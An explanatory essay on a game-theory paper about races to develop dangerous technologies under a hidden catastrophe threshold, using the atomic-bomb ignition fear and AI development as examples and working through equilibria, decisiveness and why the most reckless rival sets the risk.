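# Safety Races with a Hidden Catastrophe Threshold: Who Sets the Risk, and What More Rivals Do

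## The problem: competing with a technology that might destroy everyone

A safety race is a competition in which several parties develop the same dangerous technology and each can get ahead by taking fewer precautions. States building weapons or companies building artificial intelligence can be in one. In the worst kind of race, everyone dies if any one party goes too far, and nobody knows beforehand how far that is. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), a working paper by Mattias Polborn of Vanderbilt University's economics and political science departments, models this situation as a mathematical game. It examines who ends up setting the level of risk and whether additional rivals make it worse. Its opening example is the atomic bomb.

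### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, about eight physicists met in Berkeley, California, to work out the theory of the atomic bomb. Hans Bethe, who later headed the theory division at Los Alamos, described one of those days in a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Edward Teller came into the office and asked what would happen to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If the bomb made the surrounding air hot enough for fusion, the energy released might heat the next layer of air, and the reaction might spread around the planet. The hydrogen in the oceans raised the same worry.

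J. Robert Oppenheimer took the question of ignition to Arthur Compton, who directed the project's Chicago laboratory. Compton concluded that if ignition was possible, "these bombs must never be made", according to his memoir as quoted in RealClearHistory's *Truman Unleashes Dawn of Atomic Age* (2017). "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis", he wrote, than to run a chance of ending mankind. But he and Oppenheimer pressed ahead because they worried that German scientists were also trying to build a bomb, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

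The Germans had a similar fear, though theirs was that fission, the splitting of nuclei, might continue without end. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a fission reaction would stay under control with absolute certainty, and got no final answer. Speer recalled that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" that the earth under his rule might turn into a glowing star. Polborn takes this as a sign that the fear contributed to Hitler's decision against a bomb programme. The longer extract that Ord gives in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) makes this look less likely. Speer also wrote that his talks with the physicists had confirmed Hitler's view that "there was not much profit in the matter", and that Hitler joked that scientists might some day set the globe on fire, but long after his own death. Hitler seems to have been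 put off more by the project's poor prospects than by its danger.

Polborn also repeats a story from the mathematician Stanisław Ulam. On the drive to the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, in July 1945, Enrico Fermi said it would take a miracle to ignite the atmosphere, and put the chance of a miracle at about ten percent. He was joking, not estimating the risk. Hours before the test, Fermi was also taking bets on whether it would destroy the world. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the army, was at first displeased but later decided the talk had calmed people's nerves, according to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021).

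### What the physicists calculated

Bethe had looked at Teller's question in 1942, found ignition "just incredibly unlikely", and soon convinced Teller and Oppenheimer. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote out a full argument in a secret 1946 report, which *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains. A fire spreads only if the burning region makes energy faster than it loses it. Hot nitrogen makes energy by fusing, but free electrons in the hot gas take up some of that energy and give it off as X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The three physicists compared gain and loss over a range of temperatures, using a deliberately generous guess at how readily nitrogen fuses, and found that the loss was always larger.

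Bethe (1946) gave the public a simpler comparison. A bomb heats the air or water next to it to roughly one million degrees. The centre of an ordinary star is at about twenty million degrees, and even there the important reactions take millions of years, far too slow for an explosion. He judged the bombs of the day "safe by enormous margins".

In 1945, physicists had no data on how often colliding nitrogen nuclei fuse, so, according to Wiescher and Langanke, they could not deem ignition of the atmosphere impossible. Measurements from an accelerator at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the early 1950s showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than Teller and his colleagues had assumed. The atmosphere did not ignite even in the largest Soviet test, in 1961, which released 50 megatons, about 2,500 times Trinity's yield of about 20 kilotons.

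### "Three in a million"

According to Nautilus, the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in *The American Weekly* in 1959, titled "The bomb—the end of the world?" Buck wrote that Compton had told her he would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of vaporizing the earth was more than about three in a million, and that the actual calculation came out slightly lower. Polborn takes the three-in-a-million figure from Richard Rhodes's 1986 history of the bomb.

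Compton's figure is almost certainly worthless as a measure of the risk. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent 2003) compared it with the analysis by Konopinski and his colleagues, and found no probability of catastrophe there and nothing from which anyone could derive one. In 2000 Kent asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary. Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head", and called it "far, far too large". Bethe had earlier written that Buck "completely misunderstood" Compton. Kent is less sure of that, because Compton apparently never tried to correct her, which would have been easy to do. (Horgan's account gives the odds as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.) If Kent is right to doubt that Buck misunderstood Compton, the figure does show how large a risk of ending the world one of the project's leaders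 thought acceptable for the sake of the bomb.

Polborn dismisses the figure for a different reason. Any given simulation of the explosion either ends in ignition or does not, so the risk depends on the chance of having picked the wrong model, and bomb designers did sometimes pick the wrong one. In the Castle Bravo test of 1954, they wrongly treated one form of lithium in the fuel as inert, and the bomb's yield was about three times what they had predicted. Ord cites the same test and adds that wartime secrecy had kept the ignition calculation from any outside review. Polborn suggests that 1 percent might have been a more realistic estimate of the danger. That looks high for ignition, since Bethe's safety margin was many powers of ten and an error like Castle Bravo's would have reduced it only slightly. The comparison is still a fair warning against trusting a confident calculation too far.

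### What the bomb has in common with other races

Apart from the physics, the 1942 case has three features. First, there is a danger point that nobody can locate in advance. It turned out to lie beyond the explosive yield of anything yet built, but the people deciding in 1942 did not know that. Second, the catastrophe is shared. As Ord notes, a secret German programme could have set it off just as well as the American one, so American caution alone could not keep Americans safe. Third, whoever goes further gets an advantage, which in this case might have been victory in the war.

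The advantage and the shared catastrophe create opposing incentives. The advantage is the only reason for any country to go near the danger point, and because the catastrophe would hit everyone, a country can't protect itself just by being careful.

### Some terms from game theory and economics

Game theory is the study of situations in which each person's result depends on what the others choose. It evaluates choices by their *expected payoff*, the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A lottery ticket with a one in twenty chance of paying 100 euros has an expected payoff of 5 euros, so buying it for 6 euros loses 1 euro on average.

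Polborn defends including the end of the world in such a calculation by arguing that most people accept small risks of death for a large enough reward. They take more dangerous jobs for higher wages, though few would sell their lives at any price. His game assumes only this willingness to accept small risks. The calculation may still seem absurd, and Compton's first reaction amounts to a refusal to make it, since he thought no victory could justify any added risk. The game also allows for a player who holds that view.

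A *best response* is the choice that gives a player the highest expected payoff, given what everyone else is doing. If all the other cars drive on the left, the best response is to drive on the left. In a *Nash equilibrium*, everyone is playing a best response, so nobody gains by changing their choice alone. An equilibrium is not necessarily a good outcome. For example, a concert audience that is all standing is in equilibrium because anyone who sits down alone sees nothing, even though nobody sees better than if everyone were seated.

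A *contest* is a competition in which effort raises the chance of winning without guaranteeing it. Suppose two firms lobby for one licence, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. A firm that spends 30 against a rival's 10 has a 75 percent chance. If the rival also spends 30, each firm has an even chance of winning a licence that is worth no more than before.

A *public good* benefits everyone, including those who did nothing to provide it. One example is a flood wall around a town, which protects only as well as its lowest stretch, because that is where the water comes in. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described goods of this kind in 1983 under the name "weakest link". Restraint with a dangerous technology works in the same way, since the least careful developer determines the danger for all. Polborn adds that restraint also puts the careful player at a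 disadvantage in the contest, whereas people who build their stretch of the flood wall high don't lose a prize to their neighbours by doing so.

### Why more users usually make things worse

An *externality* is an effect of someone's choice that falls on other people and that the chooser has no reason to count. Fishing is the standard example. Suppose an extra day on a lake brings a boat 100 euros' worth of fish but thins out the stock, reducing later catches by 300 euros in total. A sole owner would bear the whole loss, so he stays ashore. If two boats share the lake equally, each bears 150 euros of the damage from its own extra day, which is still more than the 100 it gains. With four boats, each bears only 75, so all four go out. Each gains 100 euros from its own trip but loses 300 from the four trips combined.

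A day's fishing did the same damage however many people fished, but the more there were, the less of that damage fell on the person who caused it. This is why economists normally expect a shared resource to suffer as the number of users grows, and the same reasoning applies to factories that send smoke over one valley. Technology races look like another example. *The IAEA Solution*, a study of technological competition between great powers, starts by observing that new technologies often bring "private benefits and broadly distributed risks". One would therefore guess that a race with ten developers is more dangerous than a race with two.

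### The game and its findings

In Polborn's game, two or more players each develop their own version of a technology and simultaneously choose how loosely to restrict it. This choice is called the activity level. It could be the yield of a bomb or how much an AI system may do on its own. A higher level makes the technology stronger and more dangerous. If even one player's level reaches an unknown point, the hidden threshold, the technology destroys all the players. Otherwise they enter a contest for a prize, and a stronger technology gives a player a better chance of winning. Safety requires no spending in this game, and its only disadvantage is that it makes the technology weaker.

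Polborn finds that in equilibrium all players choose the same activity level, even if some care far more about winning than others. He also finds that the most reckless player, meaning the one for whom winning is worth the most relative to the loss from a catastrophe, alone determines which levels can last.

The remaining finding is that adding competitors beyond two reduces recklessness, whereas adding boats to the lake makes overfishing worse. Competition still creates the danger, since a developer alone would choose a safer level. Two is therefore the worst number of competitors, provided that no player values winning more than survival. Part of the reason for the difference is that each fisherman bears a smaller share of the damage as more boats arrive, while a player who dies in a catastrophe loses just as much however many others die too.

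The outcome can still be unsafe. If a small lead in strength almost guarantees victory, every player drops all restrictions, even when winning is worth only a tiny fraction to them of what they stand to lose.

The main application Polborn has in mind for his game is artificial intelligence. A company that lets its system act more freely has a more useful product, but may also be closer to building something that people can no longer control. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) had already argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that competitive pressure could lead AI companies to spend too little on safety, and that the companies faced a collective action problem. Polborn suggests that the catastrophe in his game, which does not have to be extinction, could stand for AI replacing most traditional jobs so quickly that all the players end up worse off.

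Polborn's other application is to criminal gangs fighting for control of a city. Each gang chooses how violent to be, and more violence gives it a better chance of winning. But if violence passes a certain level, which the gangs do not know, the government will crack down on all of them. They would all prefer to stay below that level, but as long as no crackdown comes, each gang does better by being a little more violent than the rest. He offers this as an explanation of why gangs so often fail to hold back.

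## The game, and why all players choose the same level

### The danger

Polborn's game has N players, with N at least two. Each player chooses an activity level x between 0 and a maximum at which the player has dropped every restriction.

The danger depends on the risk curve, F(x), which is the probability that the hidden threshold lies at or below x. Polborn assumes that F is zero up to some low level, which everybody knows to be safe, and rises from there. Even at the maximum level, F stays below 1, because the technology may turn out to be harmless however loosely people use it. The players agree on this curve and differ only in how much winning is worth to them.

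Because all the players share one threshold, the chance of catastrophe depends only on the highest level any of them chooses. Suppose three players choose 10, 20 and 30. If the threshold is 25, the third player sets off the catastrophe alone. If it is above 30, nobody does. The first two players could drop to 0, and the chance of catastrophe would still be F(30).

The total risk depends heavily on there being only one threshold. If five laboratories each ran an independent 10 percent risk of a fatal accident, the chance of at least one accident would be about 41 percent. In Polborn's game, five players at a level where F(x) is 10 percent run a combined risk of 10 percent, because that level is either safe for all five or fatal for all five. A single threshold suits a danger like a nuclear bomb igniting the atmosphere. That was a question about physics, so once one bomb had gone off harmlessly,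 a second of the same kind would have added little risk. A single threshold suits accidents caused by human error much less well, since every additional laboratory can make its own mistakes.

### The contest

In the contest that follows if no catastrophe happens, player i wins with probability

x_i^α / (x_1^α + x_2^α + … + x_N^α)

The exponent α measures the decisiveness of the contest. When α is 1, a player's chance of winning is their share of the total, as with the two lobbying firms, so a player at 30 beats a player at 10 three times out of four. With the same lead, the player at 30 wins nine times out of ten when α is 2, and almost always when α is 10. As α falls towards zero, every player's chance approaches 1/N regardless of the levels. The formula can also describe how players divide a prize, such as a market, and the calculations stay the same.

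Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who introduced it in 1980. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) explains that it is common partly because it is the only formula with a few simple properties. A player's chance of winning rises with their own level and falls with anyone else's, and a third contestant does not affect how two others compare. Multiplying everybody's level by the same number also leaves everyone's chances the same, so only the ratios between levels matter. A lead of 2 over 1 is worth as much as a lead of 20 over 10, and a player with any positive level, however small, is certain to beat rivals who are all at 0.

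In the usual version of the contest, effort costs money, and contestants lose what they spend whether they win or not. When decisiveness, α, is above 2, no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. Two equal contestants would each have to spend α/4 of the prize, which is more than the half of the prize each can expect to win. Each would do better to quit, but if one quits, the other can win by spending almost nothing. Polborn's players spend nothing to lift a restriction, so only the fear of catastrophe can hold them back.

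### What a prize ratio means

A player who wins gets π_i, a player who survives but loses gets 0, and in a catastrophe everyone gets −1. The expected payoff of player i is therefore

U_i = [1 − F(highest x)] × (chance of winning) × π_i − F(highest x)

The 0 and the −1 are arbitrary, like the zero and the size of a degree on a thermometer. Only the prize ratio π_i carries information about the player. The ratio comes from a method of measuring preferences that Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later developed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the method with a choice of holidays. Somebody likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We can find out how much better Cardiff is by offering them a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam. If they are indifferent when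 the chance of Cardiff is three quarters, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

Amsterdam corresponds to catastrophe in Polborn's game, Bangkok to surviving as a loser, and Cardiff to winning. The traveller's gain from going to Cardiff instead of Bangkok is a third of the gain from going to Bangkok instead of Amsterdam, so this traveller's prize ratio would be one third.

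A player with a prize ratio of 0 would not accept any added risk of catastrophe to win, which was Compton's first reaction to the bomb. A player with a ratio of 0.5 would give up certain survival as a loser for a two in three chance of victory and a one in three chance of catastrophe. A player with a ratio of 1 would accept a coin toss between victory and catastrophe. Polborn thinks almost everyone would refuse that coin toss whatever the prize, and he uses a ratio of 1 as the upper limit for one of his results.

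Estimates of the value of life give some idea of which ratios are plausible. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster growth. He sets the value of being dead at 0 and uses a typical American figure of about $250,000 for a year of life to get a value of about 6 for living as people do today. In one version of his model, a 55-fold rise in consumption lifts that value from 6 to 10. The gain is 4 and the possible loss is 6, so the prize ratio is about 0.67. Consumption would have to rise about 400-fold for the ratio to reach 1. In another version, extra consumption loses its value faster and no amount of wealth can lift the value of life above 7, so the ratio is at most one sixth. Jones does not calculate these ratios himself, and his gains go to a whole population rather than to the winner of a contest, but they support Polborn's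 view that a ratio above 1 would be unusual.

A high ratio can mean that a player badly wants to win or that they do not much mind the catastrophe, and the game treats both cases alike. A player might not much mind the catastrophe if they expect to lose everything anyway when a rival wins.

### Why nobody stays behind

The examples from here on use two players, each with a prize ratio of 0.5, in a contest with a decisiveness of 1. The risk rises in a straight line, by one percentage point for each unit of x, up to a maximum level of 80. Polborn also uses a straight-line risk curve as an example, but with different values. The figures below follow from his formulas and do not appear in his paper.

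If both players stay at 0, there is no danger and each has an even chance of the prize, for an expected payoff of 0.25. Suppose instead that one is at 10 and the other at 30. The chance of catastrophe is 30 percent, and the cautious player wins only a quarter of the time if they both survive. That player's expected payoff is 0.7 × 0.25 × 0.5 − 0.3, or about −0.21. Moving up to 30 would give the cautious player an even chance of winning and raise the payoff to about −0.13. The danger would stay the same, because the other player had already taken it to 30 percent.

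In equilibrium, all players choose the same level, because any player below the highest level could catch up without adding to the danger and so improve its chance of winning. This argument works for any number of players and any risk curve.

The size of the prize does not affect the level players choose. A player who would risk a great deal to win and one who would risk almost nothing end up with the same restrictions, because catching up has no downside and even a small prize is then worth having. The cautious player would prefer everyone to take less risk, but no player can make the others do so.

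Polborn's statement of the result leaves out one exception. A player with a prize ratio of exactly 0 gains nothing from a better chance of winning. If that player also holds Compton's first view, every level up to the highest is equally good to them, and they might well stay behind. The result therefore requires every prize ratio to be above 0.

The equal-level result also depends on looser restrictions being free. Polborn briefly considers a version in which x is an investment that costs money. A player behind the leader then pays for each increase in x but still adds no danger, while a player at the front both pays and adds danger. Because raising x suddenly becomes less attractive at the leader's level, players who value winning about equally still choose exactly the same level, but someone who values it much less may choose a lower one. This version probably describes AI companies better,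 since a more powerful system usually needs more computing power as well as fewer restrictions.

Finally, the proof covers only pure strategies, where each player picks one level. In a mixed strategy, a player chooses at random among several levels, as a footballer taking penalties might choose between left and right. Players would then often end up at different levels, and the highest level chosen would set the risk. Polborn does not analyse mixed strategies, so his results don't show what would happen if rivals used them.

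### Which levels can last

In any equilibrium all players choose the same level, but some common levels are not equilibria because one of the players would want to go higher.

The maximum is always an equilibrium, which Polborn calls maximal recklessness. If everyone else has dropped all restrictions, a player who keeps some loses strength and makes nobody safer, and no player can go higher. This holds even if the maximum brings an 80 percent chance of death, as in the example, and even if winning is worth almost nothing.

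A lower level can last only if no player gains by going above it. Suppose all N players are at the same level x, and one goes up by one percent. That player's chance of winning rises from 1/N by α(N−1)/N² percentage points. With two players and a decisiveness of 1, it rises by a quarter of a percentage point, from 50 to 50.25 percent. Multiplying this increase by the prize ratio π and by the chance of surviving to collect the prize gives its value.

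The player has to weigh this gain against the extra danger. Polborn measures this danger with the survival elasticity, ε(x), which is the percentage fall in the chance of survival when x rises by one percent. In his example, the chance of survival falls from 0.6 to 0.588 when the level rises from 100 to 101. The fall of 0.012 is 2 percent of 0.6, so the elasticity is 2.

A catastrophe costs the player 1 for the catastrophe itself, plus the π/N that the player could otherwise expect to win. The total loss is 1 + π/N, and the one percent rise in x makes it more likely by ε(x) percent of the chance of survival. Both the gain and the cost contain the chance of survival, so it cancels out. Going higher does not pay if

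α(N−1)π / N² ≤ ε(x) × (1 + π/N)

Dividing both sides by 1 + π/N gives the marginal condition:

α(N−1)π / (N(N+π)) ≤ ε(x)

The left side describes the temptation to go further, which grows with decisiveness and the prize. The right side describes how quickly the danger grows. When the players' prize ratios differ, the formula uses the highest, π_N, because the player with that ratio has the most to gain from going further. The condition covers only very small steps, and with several rivals a large jump can benefit a player even where a small step does not. This cannot happen with two players and a straight-line risk curve, because each further step ahead of a single rival adds less to the chance of winning than the step before.

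In the two-player example, the left side is 0.5 / (2 × 2.5), which is 0.1. The survival elasticity is x / (100 − x). At a level of 5 it is only about 0.05, so the players would not stay there. If both are at 5, each has an expected payoff of about 0.19. One of them can raise its own payoff to about 0.20 by going to 8, which lowers the other's to about 0.10. The other would then want to go to about 9. If they kept taking turns, the steps would shrink until both were at about 9.1, where the elasticity reaches 0.1.

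At that point, which is the best equilibrium, the chance of catastrophe is 9.1 percent. Each player's expected payoff is about 0.136, a little over half of the 0.25 each would get if both stayed at 0. Each still wins half the time, so the whole loss comes from the risk of catastrophe, which neither player wanted and neither can remove alone.

Every level above 9.1 is also an equilibrium. The elasticity keeps rising with x, so raising x is even less attractive at those levels, and lowering it alone still doesn't help. If both players are at 40, each has an expected payoff of −0.25, which is worse than surviving as a loser for certain. Both would prefer to be at 10, but the first to move there would still face a 40 percent chance of death and would win only a fifth of the time. Whether the players end up at 9.1, 40 or 80 depends on what they expect of each other, which the marginal condition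 does not determine.

Polborn points out that the risk in this calculation does not depend on the slope of the risk curve. If each unit of x added two percentage points of risk instead of one, the players in the best equilibrium would stop at about 4.5, and the chance of catastrophe would again be 9.1 percent. When the technology is more dangerous, the players stop at a lower level, but only low enough to keep the risk the same.

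The players also never stay completely safe, even when there is a range that everyone knows to be safe. Polborn assumes that the risk curve has no sudden bends, so it must still be flat at the edge of the safe range. The first small step beyond that edge adds almost no risk but adds as much strength as any other step of that size. If everyone is at the edge, anyone with a positive prize ratio wants to go a little further.

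### How decisiveness raises the risk

Decisiveness, α, appears in the marginal condition only as a multiplier on the left side. If α is ten times larger, so is the temptation, and the survival elasticity must be ten times higher before the players stop. In the two-player example, this affects the best equilibrium as follows.

| Decisiveness (α) | Chance of winning with a 10 percent lead | Chance of catastrophe | Each player's expected payoff |
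|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 9% | 0.14 |
| 3 | 57% | 23% | −0.04 |
| 10 | 72% | 50% | −0.38 |
| 40 | 98% | 80% | −0.75 |

When α is above 2.5, the payoff is negative, and each player would be better off giving up the prize for good if that made everyone stay safe. When α is 10, a player with a small lead is still far from certain to win, yet the best equilibrium has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone. When α is 40 or higher, the only equilibrium is maximal recklessness.

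Polborn proves that this happens for any positive prize ratio if the decisiveness is high enough. In the extreme case, even the smallest lead always wins. Two players at the same level then have an even chance, and either could guarantee victory by going slightly higher. That adds almost no danger, so it is worth doing even for a very small prize. The same is true at every level until they reach the maximum.

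The proof assumes that even the maximum level leaves some chance of survival. If the risk curve reached 100 percent there, the survival elasticity would grow without limit near the maximum, and the players would always stop below it. Even so, in the straight-line case, the risk at which they stopped would approach 100 percent as decisiveness grew.

The result is worrying for small prizes only if real contests are decisive enough. In the example, maximal recklessness becomes the only possible outcome when decisiveness reaches roughly 16 divided by the prize ratio, as long as the ratio is small. For a ratio of 0.01, that is about 1,600. In such a contest, a player with a lead of a tenth of one percent would win five times out of six. An election or an auction can be that decisive, but developing a new technology usually involves far too much luck. Small prizes are therefore less dangerous in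 practice than the theorem alone suggests, but a prize ratio near 0.5 produces alarming risks at ordinary values of α.

α is also meaningful only relative to the scale used. The radius of a bomb's blast grows roughly with the cube root of its yield, so a contest with a decisiveness of 1 when measured by yield has a decisiveness of 3 when measured by radius. The survival elasticity also triples, so the marginal condition gives the same answer on both scales. To estimate the danger of a real race, one would have to know how strongly a lead affects the outcome compared with how quickly it adds to the risk.

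Decisiveness has a similar effect in a different game. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), two states of unequal capability give up some safety for better performance, and in the basic version only the winner's technology can cause a disaster. If neither state knows the other's capability, the risk, unless it is zero, always rises with decisiveness. If both capabilities are public, the paper proves only that the risk is higher in an extremely decisive race than in one that is almost pure chance. Who wins depends on the difference between the two performances, not their ratio. A very small lead therefore barely raises the chance of winning, and when decisiveness is low enough both states choose full safety. Polborn's players cannot do that in the straight-line example, because the smallest positive level beats a rival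 at 0 for certain.

Emery-Xu and his co-authors illustrate the effect with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Nobody could tell whether extra effort would bring success closer, and American, German and Soviet physicists went on publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American government began to spend heavily on the bomb. It later went ahead with the Trinity test despite Teller's fears. This history fits the theory but is weak evidence for it. The United States entered the war in December 1941, which made winning the race far more valuable at about the same time as the race became more decisive. Either change could explain the greater willingness to take risks.

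### A developer with no rivals

All the danger in Polborn's game comes from competition. A lone developer wins at any activity level, so its expected payoff is [1 − F(x)] × π − F(x), which is highest when F(x) is zero. Looser restrictions would only add danger, so the developer stays within the safe range, however high the prize ratio. The marginal condition gives the same answer, because its left side contains N − 1, which is zero for a single player.

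This result depends on the prize having a fixed size. In the game, a looser restriction makes it easier to beat a rival but never makes the prize larger. That assumption may be reasonable for a weapon meant to win a particular war, but it is much less reasonable for artificial intelligence, because a system allowed to do more on its own is more useful to its owner even if nobody else has one.

Even a decision-maker with no rivals may accept a good deal of risk when the benefits grow with the technology. Jones considers a society without rivals that decides how long to use an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent a year and brings a 1 percent chance of extinction each year. If the value of life has no ceiling in the model, the best choice is to use the AI for 40 years, at a total extinction risk of about one in three. With the ceiling of 7, the best choice is four and a half years, at a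 total risk of 4 percent. If the yearly chance of extinction is 2 percent, the best choice in both versions is not to use the AI at all. Jones describes the yearly risks as "completely made up", so these totals are not estimates of the real danger.

A formula in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) connects the two cases. Their firms keep improving a technology while each further improvement becomes more dangerous. In one example, a firm's profit grows at a steady rate with its own technology, and a separate parameter sets how much of the market it can take from its rival. If it can take none, it stops when the danger of going on has risen to the rate at which profit grows. If its profit also does not grow, it stops at once, as Polborn's lone developer does. With the values that Fudenberg and Koh use for one of their charts, it would run a total risk of about 22 percent before stopping.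 They do not give this figure, but it follows from their formula.

When the prize grows, competition adds to a danger that would exist without it, though how much it adds depends on the model. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares three racing AI laboratories with the same laboratories under a common rule on their research. In an illustrative calculation, the contest for the prize accounts for 65 percent of the extra risk of catastrophe if the risk at full speed is 75 percent, and 44 percent if that risk is 25 percent.

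## Why the most reckless player decides

The marginal condition contains only one prize ratio, π_N, which belongs to the most reckless player. The other players' ratios have no effect on which levels can last, however many cautious players there are. Polborn proves that this holds for rises in x of any size.

### The proof

Suppose all N players are at the same level x, and one of them considers moving up to y. The move raises the chance of catastrophe from F(x) to F(y). It also changes the player's chance of both surviving and winning, which was [1 − F(x)] / N and becomes

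[1 − F(y)] × y^α / ((N−1)x^α + y^α)

If W stands for the change in this chance, moving up pays when

π × W > F(y) − F(x)

The right side is the added danger, which is the same for everyone. W is also the same, because all players start at the same level, compete in the same contest and believe in the same risk curve. Only π differs between them.

For example, a move might add three percentage points to the chance of surviving and winning, and one point to the chance of catastrophe. Any player with a prize ratio above one third would then gain from it. A player with a ratio of 0.5 would make the move, and a player with a ratio of 0.1 would not. The opposite can never happen, because a higher ratio only makes the same improvement worth more. (A very large rise can cut the chance of survival so much that W is negative, and then nobody wants it.)

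If the most reckless player does not want to move up to a given level, nobody does. A common level below the maximum can therefore last if and only if the most reckless player would not benefit from moving to any higher level. There is no need to check downward moves, because a player who moves down alone loses strength without making anyone safer.

The highest prize ratio determines which common levels can last, but not which of them the players reach, so Polborn's formal statement that the common level "depends only on" that ratio slightly overstates the result. The most reckless player limits how safe the race can be, but maximal recklessness is always an equilibrium, whatever the players' preferences.

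### A race between three players

Suppose three players have prize ratios of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. Decisiveness is 1, and the risk again rises by one percentage point for each unit of x. The table shows the risk at which each player would no longer want to go further if the others were at the same level, along with each player's expected payoff. Polborn does not give these figures, but they follow from his formulas.

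| Prize ratio | Risk at which the player stops | Expected payoff if all stay safe | Expected payoff in the best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.1% | 0.02 | −0.07 |
| 0.1 | 2.1% | 0.03 | −0.06 |
| 0.5 | 8.7% | 0.17 | 0.07 |

In the best equilibrium, the chance of catastrophe is 8.7 percent, the level at which the third player stops. If the first player became bolder and its ratio rose from 0.05 to 0.4, the risk would stay the same, because the first player would still stop before the third. If the third player's ratio fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the risk would fall to 2.1 percent.

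Making this race safer therefore requires changing the mind of the most reckless player, and that reduces the risk only until another player becomes the most reckless. If the first player's ratio had already risen to 0.4, cutting the third player's from 0.5 to 0.1 would lower the risk only to 7.3 percent. A newcomer more reckless than the rest would raise the risk again.

The two cautious players have negative payoffs in the best equilibrium. Each would rather give up the prize for good if that made everyone stay safe. They still go up to 8.7, because the danger exists whether or not they follow. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar effect in a model of a race to develop artificial general intelligence. The risk appears in every player's payoff, so it cancels out of the decision about when to deploy, and making the catastrophe worse deters nobody.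 In Polborn's game, the danger cancels out only for players who are catching up. A player who would go beyond all the others still has to take it into account, so that player's preferences matter.

The most reckless player does not benefit from this influence. It wins a third of the time, like the others, and its payoff is less than half what it would be if everyone stayed safe. It would also be better off if all three stopped at a risk of 2.1 percent, which would give it a payoff of 0.14. But it could not keep a promise to stop there, because with the others at 2.1 percent, it would do even better by going to about 8 percent, and the others would then follow.

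The result also requires that players who choose equal levels be equally likely to win. Suppose instead that at equal levels one weak player would win 5 percent of the time and two strong players 47.5 percent each. Raising x by one percent then adds about 0.05 percentage points to the weak player's chance of winning, but about 0.25 to a strong player's. If the weak player has a prize ratio of 0.5 and the strong players have 0.2, the weak player stops at a risk of 2.3 percent and the strong players at 4.4 percent. The strong players then set the risk, although they care less about winning. Polborn does not consider unequal strength, but in a real race a weak player who badly wants to win may affect the risk less than a strong player who is only moderately ambitious.

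### Weakest links

A similar theory applies to the flood wall from the introduction. Suppose three families each pay for their own stretch of wall. If each could set the height for everyone while paying only for its own stretch, they would choose 2, 3 and 4 metres. No family builds higher than its lowest neighbour, because the extra height costs money and keeps out no water. The first family never builds above 2 metres, whatever the others do.

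Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, show that the equilibria of such a game are all the common heights from zero up to the lowest that any player prefers, which here is 2 metres. Hirshleifer expected people to settle on the best of these. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applies the same reasoning to computer systems that are only as reliable as their least careful programmer or administrator. The person who gains least from a working system per unit of effort limits its reliability.

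In the weakest-link game, as in Polborn's, everyone chooses the same level and one player limits how good the outcome can be. The games differ in whether all the players would gain by moving past that limit together. Hirshleifer (1985) showed in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to a diagram in his original paper, that once two players reach the less willing one's limit, a further rise helps one only at the other's expense. The first family is satisfied at 2 metres and would lose by paying for a third. In Polborn's game, by contrast, all the players would gain if they moved down together from the best equilibrium, including the one whose preferences prevent it.

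The contest causes this difference. In Polborn's game, restraint puts a player at a disadvantage only if the others do not show the same restraint, whereas a metre of wall costs the same however high the neighbours build. The contrast is clearest when all players are alike. Varian shows that identical people in a weakest-link problem provide the effort that is best for the group, however many there are, if they reach the best equilibrium. In Polborn's game, two identical players with prize ratios of 0.5 still run a 9.1 percent risk that neither wants.

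The theory of weakest links also suggests that the one-player result depends on what the players know about each other. If everyone knows how high each family wants to build, making bricks cheaper for the family that already wants 4 metres has no effect on the wall. *On the voluntary provision of “weakest‐link” public goods* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2019) examines the case in which people do not know one another's costs. Lowering even one player's likely costs then benefits everyone, presumably because any player might turn out to be the weakest link, so each one's likely costs affect how much the others think it is worth contributing.

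In Polborn's model, the players know one another's prize ratios. If they did not, a player might have to guess how far the most reckless rival would go, and everyone's ratio could matter. The players might not end up at the same level, since nobody can exactly match a rival whose choice they cannot predict. Real laboratories and governments are often unsure how badly their rivals want to win, so this assumption seriously limits the result.

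### The free driver

Most environmental problems involve free riders, who leave the expensive work to others. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, describes the opposite problem. A country could cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere, much as the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo lowered average temperatures by about half a degree. Weitzman cites an estimated cost of about eight billion dollars a year, which a country with a medium-sized economy could pay alone. Countries suffering from extreme heat might want a lot of cooling, while others might fear what it would do to their weather. Since the cost is small, the country that wants the most cooling, which Weitzman calls the free driver, can provide it for everybody.

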